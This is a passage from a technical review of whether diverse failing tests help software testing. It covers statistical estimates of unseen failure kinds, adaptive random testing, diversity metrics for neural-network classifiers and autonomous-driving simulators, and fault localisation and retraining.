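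Furthest-point sampling reduces dispersion by placing each new test as far as possible from all earlier ones. It spreads the test budget evenly over the whole input space, including large areas where the system is safe. Sorokin and colleagues used it to build alternative reference sets for parking, and random search again had the best average CID.

### Estimates of unseen kinds of failure

Another approach uses how often each known kind of failure has appeared to estimate how many kinds have not yet been found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrows the statistics from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of animals. Each test corresponds to an animal, and each kind of program behaviour corresponds to a species. When the method is applied to failures, each cluster of failures can count as a species.

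Suppose a campaign has found 40 failures in 12 clusters. Five clusters contain one failure each, three contain two each, and the other four contain the remaining 29.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new cluster is the number of clusters seen once, f₁, divided by the number of failures, n:

U = f₁ / n = 5/40 = 12.5%

If we remove one of the 40 failures at random, there is a 5 in 40 chance that it was the only one in its cluster. In that case, it would have been a new kind of failure to someone who had seen only the other 39.

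The 12.5% applies to the next failure, not the next simulation. If 2.6% of tests fail, as in the 2022 lane-keeping experiment with random roads, the chance that the next simulation reveals a new kind of failure is about 0.3%.

Chao1 estimates the total number of kinds from the number of clusters found, S, and the numbers seen once and twice, f₁ and f₂:

Ŝ = S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + (39/40) · 25/6 = 16.06

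The campaign has therefore found about 12 of 16 kinds. Statisticians treat Chao1 as an estimate of the minimum number of kinds, because any number of others may be too rare to appear in the sample.

Such a small sample leaves much room for error in the Chao1 estimate of about 16. If one failure from the three clusters seen twice had fallen in a large cluster instead, there would be six clusters seen once and two seen twice, and the estimate would be 20.8. If one failure from a large cluster had fallen in one of the five clusters seen once, the estimate would be 13.95.

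Both estimates also depend on the clustering. If the threshold is so strict that every failure forms its own cluster, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next failure will be a new kind, and the Chao1 formula doesn't work because it divides by f₂, which is 0. A tester can repeat the calculation at several thresholds to see how much the estimates change.

### Why adaptive search breaks the assumptions

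Good–Turing assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same distribution. Random testing satisfies this assumption, but most test generators use earlier results to choose the next test.

A generator that exploits a failure produces near-copies of it, so a cluster with one member soon has ten. f₁ falls towards 0, and so does the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure. The estimate is then accurate for the next few tests, because the generator is unlikely to find anything new while it keeps altering the same road. But it gives little information about the rest of the input space. A generator that avoids earlier failures keeps many clusters at a single member, which makes the number of missing kinds look larger than it is.

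Böhme tested the estimates with AFL, the fuzzer that keeps altering inputs that reached new parts of a program. In one campaign on an image-processing library, the species were paths through the program. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6% of the total, which implies about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, the implied total had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. Across six programs, Böhme nevertheless reports that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the campaign continued.

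A greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises during a campaign, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that bring it closer to that error. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and propose two classes of estimators to deal with it. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) address the same bias when predicting how quickly a fuzzer will continue to reach new code.

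Estimating what testing has not yet found remains an open problem. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimators can be unstable and often overestimate how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. Earlier evaluations had found systematic underestimates.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by treating each run as one observation, because runs with different random seeds are independent of one another, unlike tests within a run. Suppose 20 runs find 12 clusters, of which five appear in only one run and three in exactly two. Applying Chao1 to runs instead of failures gives an estimate of 12 + (19/20) · 25/6, again about 16 clusters.

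That is an estimate of how many kinds of failure the generator would find if it ran repeatedly with the same budget. As Böhme points out for AFL, such claims hold only for inputs the tool can generate. If a road generator never produces a long straight, more runs will not show that the car fails after a long straight.

### Explanations for a low or high score

The same diversity score can call for different responses, depending on what produced it. A low score may be a reason to change the generator, or it may be accurate because the system fails in only one way.

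| Score | Possible explanation | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Narrow search | Run the generator with new seeds, and run a different generator | The new failures form new clusters |
| Low | Small failure region | Score an equal number of failures from random testing | Their score is about as low |
| Low | Coarse similarity measure | Tighten the threshold, or compare recordings of the system's behaviour | Failures that had counted as alike turn out to differ |
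| High | Broad search | Run the generator with new seeds, and run a different generator | The new failures mostly fall in known clusters |
| High | Few tests | Find more failures | Repeats appear as the set grows |
| High | Irrelevant variation | Remove the variation, for example by turning all roads to face the same way, and rerun the tests | The system still fails in the same way |
| High | Invalid inputs | Apply validity rules and have a person review a sample | The score falls once the invalid tests are gone |

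The F-16 results show how hard it can be to tell whether a search was narrow or the region it targeted was small. WOGAN's 1,500 tests per run scored 0.52, compared with 0.92 for random sampling. Peltomäki and Porres consider some loss of diversity natural, because WOGAN aims for tests with low robustness, which occupy only part of the input space. But WOGAN may also have left some of that part unsearched.

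A researcher could answer this question from the existing data, without further simulation. Three-quarters of WOGAN's tests had a robustness below about 0.066, and a quarter of the random tests were below 0.060. The 50 random samples should therefore contain more than 18,000 tests in WOGAN's range. The researcher could draw 1,500 of these and cluster them. A score near 0.52 would mean that low-robustness tests are inherently similar, while a score near 0.92 would mean that WOGAN had missed much of the low-robustness region.

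The check for invalid inputs matters most when a generator can distort its tests freely. A lane-keeping simulator can reject a road that crosses itself, but no simple rule determines whether a distorted image of a 5 still shows a 5. If the network reads the image as a 6 and a person would too, the network made no mistake, and counting the image as a failure makes the failures look more varied than they are. Sorokin and colleagues limited how far the first images in each search could differ from the original and made only small changes after that. This lowers the risk but does not guarantee that every failing image still showed a 5.

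### Likelihood and severity

A set of valid, varied failures can still misrepresent how the system will fail on real roads. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones in *Synthetic vs. Real*. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset in which a search tool drove Apollo's car around a simulated San Francisco. The real ones came from reports that companies must file in California, limited to collisions where the car was driving itself.

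| | Simulated collisions (%) | Real collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 49.19 | 4.97 |
| Dark, with street lights | 49.57 | 32.62 |
| Rear-end collision | 41.37 | 63.48 |
| Side swipe | 34.60 | 17.38 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 10.11 | 0.36 |

The simulated set is more diverse than the set of real collisions by an entropy-based score. Its collision types have an effective number of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for the real collisions, and its weather conditions have an effective number of 2.0, compared with 1.7. The weather result is largely due to the design of DeepScenario, which used only sun and rain, in equal shares. The real collisions covered four kinds of weather, but about 87% happened in clear conditions, which kept the score low.

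Song and colleagues also measured distances between individual collisions and found that the simulated ones resembled real ones. The two sets therefore differ mainly in how often each kind of collision occurs, which a diversity score is not designed to measure.

The real figures are not a perfect standard either. Companies choose where and when to test, and the reports omit how many miles the cars drove in the rain. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, so the low share of collisions in rain could mean companies avoided testing in bad weather.

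A test campaign should not necessarily match the frequencies of real collisions. Only one of the 282 real collisions involved a pedestrian, and a campaign that kept to this proportion would hardly test for pedestrians. The comparison between simulated and real collisions leaves out severity, so it cannot show which were more harmful.

Some testers deliberately ignore how often each type of crash occurs. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, sorted 235 crashes from US government records into 20 clusters and generated one test from each cluster. Of these crashes, 214 happened at intersections and only one in a traffic circle. The traffic circle still got its own test, so it makes up 5% of the tests but 0.4% of the crashes.

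*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares dividing a test budget equally among types of scenario with dividing it in proportion to how often each type occurs in real driving. The equal split works better when the system fails in a rare type of scenario and worse when it fails in a common one.

Suppose a tester has 100 tests for 20 types of scenario, and the system fails in 10% of the tests of one type. If the tester divides the tests equally, that type gets five, which have a 41% chance of revealing the problem. The tester could instead divide them in proportion to how often each type occurs in real driving. If the failing type makes up 1% of real driving, it then gets one test, which has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. If it makes up half of real driving, it gets 50 tests, and the chance is more than 99%.

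Testers who want to know which failures matter most need to estimate likelihood and severity separately for each cluster. A cluster of light scrapes at parking speed and a cluster of collisions with pedestrians each add one to a cluster count, and no measure of distance between roads can show which is more severe.

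## Whether diverse tests reveal more faults and help to repair them

The usual argument for diverse tests is based on the observation that failing inputs tend to lie close together. If a car has just driven a road safely, it will probably also drive a slightly altered copy safely, so a tester learns more from a road unlike any tried before. This argument applies to all the tests in a campaign, most of which pass. Researchers also claim that a varied set of failing tests exposes more faults than a repetitive set of the same size and makes those faults easier to repair. Evidence that diverse tests are useful in general does not necessarily support this second claim.

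### Adaptive random testing and its cost

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes a method for choosing tests that differ from those already run. To choose each new test, the program draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. On numerical programs with planted errors, the method needed up to 50% fewer tests than ordinary random testing to find the first failure.

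Spreading tests out reduces the number needed to find a failure by about half at best, as a small example shows. Suppose the input space is divided into ten equal cells, and every input in one cell fails while all the others pass. Random testing has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the failing cell each time, so it needs ten tests on average. A method that never tries the same cell twice needs (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Spreading the tests out avoids repeating cells but doesn't help choose among the untried ones. If the failing inputs were scattered singly across the space, a passing test would provide no information about nearby inputs, and spreading the tests out would barely reduce the number needed.

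Arcuri and Briand objected in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011) that counting tests leaves out the time spent choosing them. The number of distances to calculate grows with the square of the number of tests. In experiments on 3,727 programs with planted errors, they found adaptive random testing highly inefficient once they included this time, because an ordinary program can often run many random tests in the time the method takes to choose one. They also criticised earlier studies for using programs that failed unrealistically often. Frequent failures keep test campaigns short, so the distance calculations take less time than they would in realistic use.

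This objection is much weaker when a simulator needs half a minute per test. Choosing each of 300 roads from ten candidates takes 10 × (0 + 1 + … + 299) = 448,500 distance calculations, which a computer can do in seconds, while simulating the roads takes two and a half hours. Rare failures are a bigger obstacle. On the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, only about one random test in 25,000 failed, so halving the number of tests needed would still leave about 12,500 simulations per failure.

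Adaptive random testing also gives testers little guidance after the first failure, when they have to choose between collecting similar failures and looking for a different fault.

### Diversity and estimated faults in image classifiers

Aghababaeyan and colleagues carried out the main early study of whether diverse tests reveal more faults in neural networks. In preliminary experiments, they compared the diversity of sets of images with the share of images that a network misclassified, and found no significant correlation. They suspected that repeated errors were hiding the effect, so they needed a way to count faults instead of errors:

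1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training data and the test data.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, the object-recognition network that they also used to calculate diversity. Add the image's true class and the wrong class that the network chose.
3. Use UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to compress these 514 numbers into fewer.
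4. Cluster the results with HDBSCAN, and discard any image that belongs to no dense group.
5. Count each remaining cluster as one fault.

The researchers tried more than 500 clustering settings for each of six pairings of a network with a dataset. The datasets contained images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers. The errors from each pairing formed between 85 and 187 clusters. For example, one network made 2,880 errors on everyday objects, which formed 187 clusters.

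The researchers then drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set, they calculated geometric diversity, the score based on a determinant, and counted the clusters containing at least one of its errors. Across six pairings and five sizes, all 30 rank correlations between the two were positive and statistically significant. A simpler score based on the standard deviation of the features had a significant positive correlation in only ten cases.

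Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold, did much worse. Testers introduced it as a counterpart to the share of a program's code that tests run. It had a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in two of 30 cases. Across seven coverage measures, there was such a correlation in 18 of 210 cases.

This evidence is about the diversity of all the tests, not just the failing ones, since the diverse sets contained correctly classified images as well as errors. These sets did not have a higher error rate, but they tended to contain more kinds of error.

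The relationship is weak, however. For the digit and clothing networks and one of the object networks, the correlations lie between 0.25 and 0.39, so a set's rank for diversity accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in its rank for clusters found. Oddly, all 30 experiments reached statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.31, the average of those reported here, roughly a third of experiments with 60 sets should miss significance by chance. The results are not fully independent, since some networks shared a dataset, but the study should be replicated before anyone relies on the exact strength of the link.

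### Whether the clusters are faults

A more basic problem is that the diversity score and the clusters both depend on VGG-16 features. A set of images that varies widely in those features will therefore tend to cover more clusters, whether or not the clusters have different causes.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. On two networks, test sets that covered more of these general clusters did not cover more of the error clusters. This makes it less likely that the main result is an artefact of the features, but the check counted clusters rather than measuring geometric diversity. A firmer test would calculate diversity with one feature network and form the clusters with another.

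The researchers also tested the clusters by retraining. For each of the ten largest clusters on two object-recognition networks, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. The original network had misclassified all of these test images.

| Network | Accuracy on unseen images from the same cluster (%) | Accuracy on other clusters (%) |
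|---|---|---|
| 12-layer convolutional network | 66.6 | 27.7 |
| ResNet20 | 69.0 | 29.8 |

Errors in the same cluster are therefore much more likely to be fixed by the same correction than errors in different clusters. They may share a fault, but they may also just share a label. The clustering used each image's true class as a feature, so one cluster could consist mostly of cats that the network mistook for dogs. Retraining on those images may make the network more likely to predict "cat", which would correct the unseen images without repairing a specific defect. Comparing the result with accuracy on other clusters of misclassified cats would help to separate the two explanations.

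The method also leaves out the rarest failures. HDBSCAN assigned no cluster to 213 of the 3,009 test errors on house numbers, and the researchers removed them. They accept that this makes their count an underestimate, but argue that testers care most about faults that cause frequent errors. That is reasonable for improving average accuracy, but in a safety test an isolated error may matter most.

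### The case for aiming at likely errors

*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that testers of neural networks should look directly for likely errors instead of seeking variety. Varied inputs help in testing ordinary programs because these have complicated structures, and different inputs run different parts of the code. A neural network applies the same few kinds of arithmetic to every input, and the tester has the precise goal of finding an input that the network misclassifies. A test should therefore rank highly if it brings the network close to a wrong answer.

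One of their scores measures this closeness directly. If i is the correct class and fⱼ(x) is the network's output for class j on image x, the margin score is

M(x) = max over j ≠ i of (fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x))

Suppose the network is given an image of a 5, and its two highest outputs are 4.0 for "5" and 3.5 for "6". The margin score is 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5. If rotating the image changes the outputs to 3.6 for "5" and 3.8 for "6", the score becomes 0.2 and the network answers "6". The margin score works like robustness with the sign reversed, so a positive score means the answer is wrong.

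The researchers altered each test image in ways that should not change its meaning, such as rotating, blurring or zooming. They used a score to pick the most promising altered version, altered that version again, and repeated this for five rounds. The table shows the results for a network that recognises 100 kinds of object and started with an accuracy of 67.7%. A lower accuracy means the score helped to find more errors.

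| Score used to choose the altered image | Accuracy after round 1 (%) | After round 3 (%) | After round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin score | 3.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Diversity, final layer of the network | 4.77 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Diversity, middle layer of the network | 7.33 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The gap was much wider for distortions too small for a person to notice. For these distortions, scores based on the network's gradient, which estimates how its output responds to tiny changes in the image, were close to ten times as effective after three rounds as the diversity scores.

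These experiments show that the margin score is better at producing errors. They are weaker evidence against diverse test sets, because the two "diversity" scores in the table measure how much the network's internal activity changes between an original image and its altered version, not how much the tests differ from one another. A tester could get high scores on every image by applying the same rotation to all of them.

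The experiments also counted how many images the network got wrong, and many of those errors may share a cause. If a network handles rotation badly, rotating thousands of images can produce thousands of errors from a single weakness. Because the original images vary widely, the failing images can differ in content even when the network fails on them for the same reason.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that diverse sets did not have higher error rates, which fits the view that diversity is a poor way to increase the number of errors. Their case for diversity depends on counting clusters. Wang and colleagues still see a role for diversity in checking whether a network treats groups of people unequally, and accept that it may suit systems that combine neural networks with ordinary software. Many self-driving systems are of this kind,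 using networks to detect objects and conventional code to plan the car's path.

A tester can also pursue both aims in one search, as Sorokin and colleagues did for language-model applications.

### Correlations in tests of driving systems

In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) proposed diversity measures for testing driving systems, based on a two-dimensional map of the tests. They describe each test by features such as speed or the number of right turns, and choose the features that best predict whether a test fails. They then project the tests onto the map so that failing and passing tests separate as clearly as possible. The area that all the tests occupy measures the diversity of the whole set, and the area where failing tests outnumber passing ones measures the diversity of the failures.

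The researchers used 28,964 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo and 5,639 lane-keeping tests. About 45% of the tests in each collection failed. From each collection, they drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests, with the share of failing tests set in advance from 5% to 75% in steps of five percentage points. They then checked which measures rose with the number of failing tests.

The area of the failing tests correlated strongly and significantly with the number of failing tests in both collections, while the area of all the tests hardly correlated with it. Average Euclidean distance had a moderate to high correlation that was not significant in both collections. An entropy measure had a strong positive correlation for Apollo but a negative one for lane keeping.

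Neelofar and Aleti interpret the strong correlation as a sign that the area of the failing tests estimates fault detection well, but the experiment made a strong correlation very likely. The samples contained between 125 and 1,875 failing tests, and more points usually occupy a larger area. The rule for overlapping regions strengthens the correlation further. Where passing and failing tests mix, a region counts only if most of its tests fail, which is far more common in a sample with 75% failures than in one with 5%.

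The "bugs" in the study are also failing scenarios, not distinct faults. Two thousand near-copies of one failure would count as 2,000 bugs.

The weak result for the whole set is also poor evidence against diversity, because the researchers fixed the number of failing tests before they measured anything, so a more diverse sample could not find more of them. A more informative experiment would draw samples of tests without regard to their results, count the kinds of failure in each, and check whether the more diverse samples contained more kinds. To study the failing tests alone, it would compare samples with equal numbers of failures.

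### The planned study of road diversity

Klikovits and colleagues designed their study to check an earlier step in the argument, whether varied roads make a car behave in varied ways. They published their plan before running the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a method to suit the results.

The researchers plan to draw 100 random sets of roads at each of four sizes (10, 20, 50 and 100 roads). For every road, a simulator has recorded the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The researchers will summarise each of these by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, which gives 20 numbers per drive. They will use these numbers to measure the distance between drives, combine the distances into a score for behavioural diversity, and test how well each of the 47 road measures correlates with that score.

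They expect a set of similar roads to produce similar driving, but think a set of varied roads may not produce varied driving. They therefore plan to examine the least and most diverse sets separately. They will also analyse the simulator's built-in driver and the camera-based network DAVE-2 separately, and will run the DAVE-2 analysis both with and without rotating the roads to a common direction.

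Even a strong correlation between road diversity and behavioural diversity would not show that diverse tests find more faults, because the study measures the diversity of all the roads and the variety in behaviour, not the number of faults. A car could drive a varied set of roads in many different ways and stay in its lane on all of them. A weak correlation would be more decisive, at least for these two drivers, because it would weaken the case for using road diversity as a substitute for behavioural diversity.

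The Apollo experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to a direct test of diversity in driving. They ran the same tool with and without behavioural guidance, and the guided version found additional failure patterns. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across existing sets of tests.

### Experiments with known faults

Researchers can plant faults instead of estimating them. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) trained 129 faulty versions, or mutants, of three image classifiers. They introduced 15 kinds of fault, such as an unsuitable learning rate, missing training images or wrong labels. A mutant's mutation score is the share of test images on which its answer differs from the original network's.

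Their proposed measure of a test set, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), uses the numbers in the network's last layer before its final answer. It first finds the centre cᵢ of the training images in each class i. For the nᵢ test images in that class, it then calculates the average distance from the centre:

LSCDᵢ = (1/nᵢ) · Σ ‖s − cᵢ‖

Here s is the list of numbers for one test image. The overall score is the average of LSCDᵢ over all classes. The researchers compared this score with distance-based surprise coverage, which measures how widely a test set covers different degrees of unfamiliarity to the network. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the mutation score.

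| Images | LSCD | Surprise coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.57 | −0.94 |
| House numbers | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.93 |
| German traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.16 | −0.99 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.25 | −0.95 |

The average correlation of 0.87 is much higher than the 0.25 to 0.39 for geometric diversity, but the two results measure different relationships. LSCD measures how far test images lie from their class centres, not from one another. A thousand copies of one unusual traffic sign would all be far from their class centre and would give that class a high score.

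The correlations also compare mutants, not many test sets with different levels of diversity. A badly trained mutant will scatter images away from their class centres, misclassify many of them and give different predictions from the original network. LSCD, accuracy and the mutation score may therefore all reflect how badly the fault damaged the mutant. Accuracy, which is not a diversity measure, correlated even more strongly with the mutation score.

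Although one dataset contains traffic signs, the study tested classifiers on separate images, not a driving system. To show that diversity helps to reveal planted faults, researchers would need to build many test sets of equal size, vary their diversity, and count how many of the faults each set reveals.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for faults in 20,375 human-written solutions that had passed the official tests for 106 problems on the programming-contest site AtCoder. For each problem, five AI coding agents each read the problem statement and one correct solution, then wrote up to 50 test inputs. The researchers counted a program as faulty only if it gave a wrong answer or crashed on a permitted input, and they checked the expected answers against several independent solutions.

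Each of the five agents exposed between 514 and 597 faulty programs that the official tests had missed, and together they exposed 906. Codex found 589 of these, and the other four agents added 317. The agents' test sets evidently missed different faulty programs.

This does not isolate the value of diversity, because five agents can also write five times as many tests as one. Comparing 50 tests chosen from the combined collection with 50 from a single agent would separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

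In the study, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the programs that the official tests had rejected, while random tests with the same limit of 50 inputs caught about 83%. But the agents had read the problem and could aim at likely mistakes, so this result supports well-chosen tests in general and does not show how much of the advantage came from variety. The programs were also contest solutions, so the proportions may be very different for a self-driving car.

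### Finding the cause of a failure

Varied failures should help engineers rule out irrelevant features of the failing roads, provided one fault causes all the failures. If the roads expose different faults, looking for a feature they all share can mislead engineers, so it helps to group the failures by likely fault first.

Software engineers automate a similar comparison with spectrum-based fault localisation. A program records which components ran in each test, then ranks them by how closely their use matches the failures. Suppose a car's planner has one routine for long straights and another for sharp bends, and it runs both on 20 near-identical failing roads. The two routines look equally suspicious. A failing road that used only the straights routine, or a passing road that used only the bends routine, would make the straights routine more suspicious.

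Perez, Abreu and van Deursen (2017) used this idea in *A Test-Suite Diagnosability Metric for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Approaches*. Their measure, DDU, multiplies three quantities:

- density, which is highest when the average test runs half of the components
- diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen tests run different combinations of components
- uniqueness, the share of components that the tests can tell apart

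Test sets that the researchers optimised for DDU gave 34% more accurate fault reports than sets optimised for branch coverage, which counts the paths taken at decision points in the code. This is direct evidence that the choice of tests affects diagnosis, but only for ordinary software. DDU measures the diversity of all the tests without using their results, so it cannot show whether the failing tests need to be diverse.

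DDU also transfers poorly to neural networks. If every neuron counts as a component and takes part in every calculation, the share of components that run, ρ, is always 1. DDU's density term, 1 − |1 − 2ρ|, is then 0, which makes the whole score 0 for any set of images. A tester would need to define components differently, for example by recording which neurons exceed a threshold, and then show that the new definition helps to locate faults.

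Varied failures help engineers rule out coincidences, but two almost identical tests, one passing and one failing, can help them find what triggers a failure. For example, only one of the two look-alike roads from Peltomäki and colleagues made the car fail. An engineer could change the passing road's five curvature values to the failing road's values one at a time and see which change makes the car fail. This pair would add little to a diversity score because the roads are so similar.

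None of the driving studies discussed here measured how quickly or accurately engineers found the cause of a failure. To test this directly, researchers could plant known faults in a driving system and give each engineer either 20 varied failures or 20 nearly identical ones. They should also vary whether the engineers receive nearby passing tests, since those might help more than extra variety among the failures.

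### Retraining on varied failures

Repairing a neural network usually means retraining it, and the cluster experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues gives some reason to expect that varied failures help. Retraining the 12-layer network on one cluster corrected about 67% of unseen errors from that cluster and 28% of those from the others. If the network's errors were split equally among ten such clusters, retraining on one would correct about 0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × 28% = 32% of them. Adding images from the other nine clusters might correct many more.

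The researchers did not test this prediction, because they added one cluster at a time. They cite earlier work on six networks in which retraining on images from every cluster significantly improved accuracy, but this does not show that the variety of the images caused the improvement. A fair test would compare a varied set of failures with a repetitive set of the same size. Ten images from each of ten clusters may be better than 100 from one cluster, or they may be too few to correct any of the ten faults.

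Diversity may not help when it is measured by neuron coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also cite a study in which retraining on inputs that increased this coverage did not make networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause errors.

A retraining experiment on a driving system would need new simulations as well as recorded images, because each steering decision changes what the car's camera sees next. A retrained network could perform better on images from old failures and still leave its lane when its new steering takes the car into situations that those images do not contain. Researchers would need to test it in simulation on the failing roads, on unseen roads from the same clusters, and on roads where the original network had passed, in case the repair introduced new failures.
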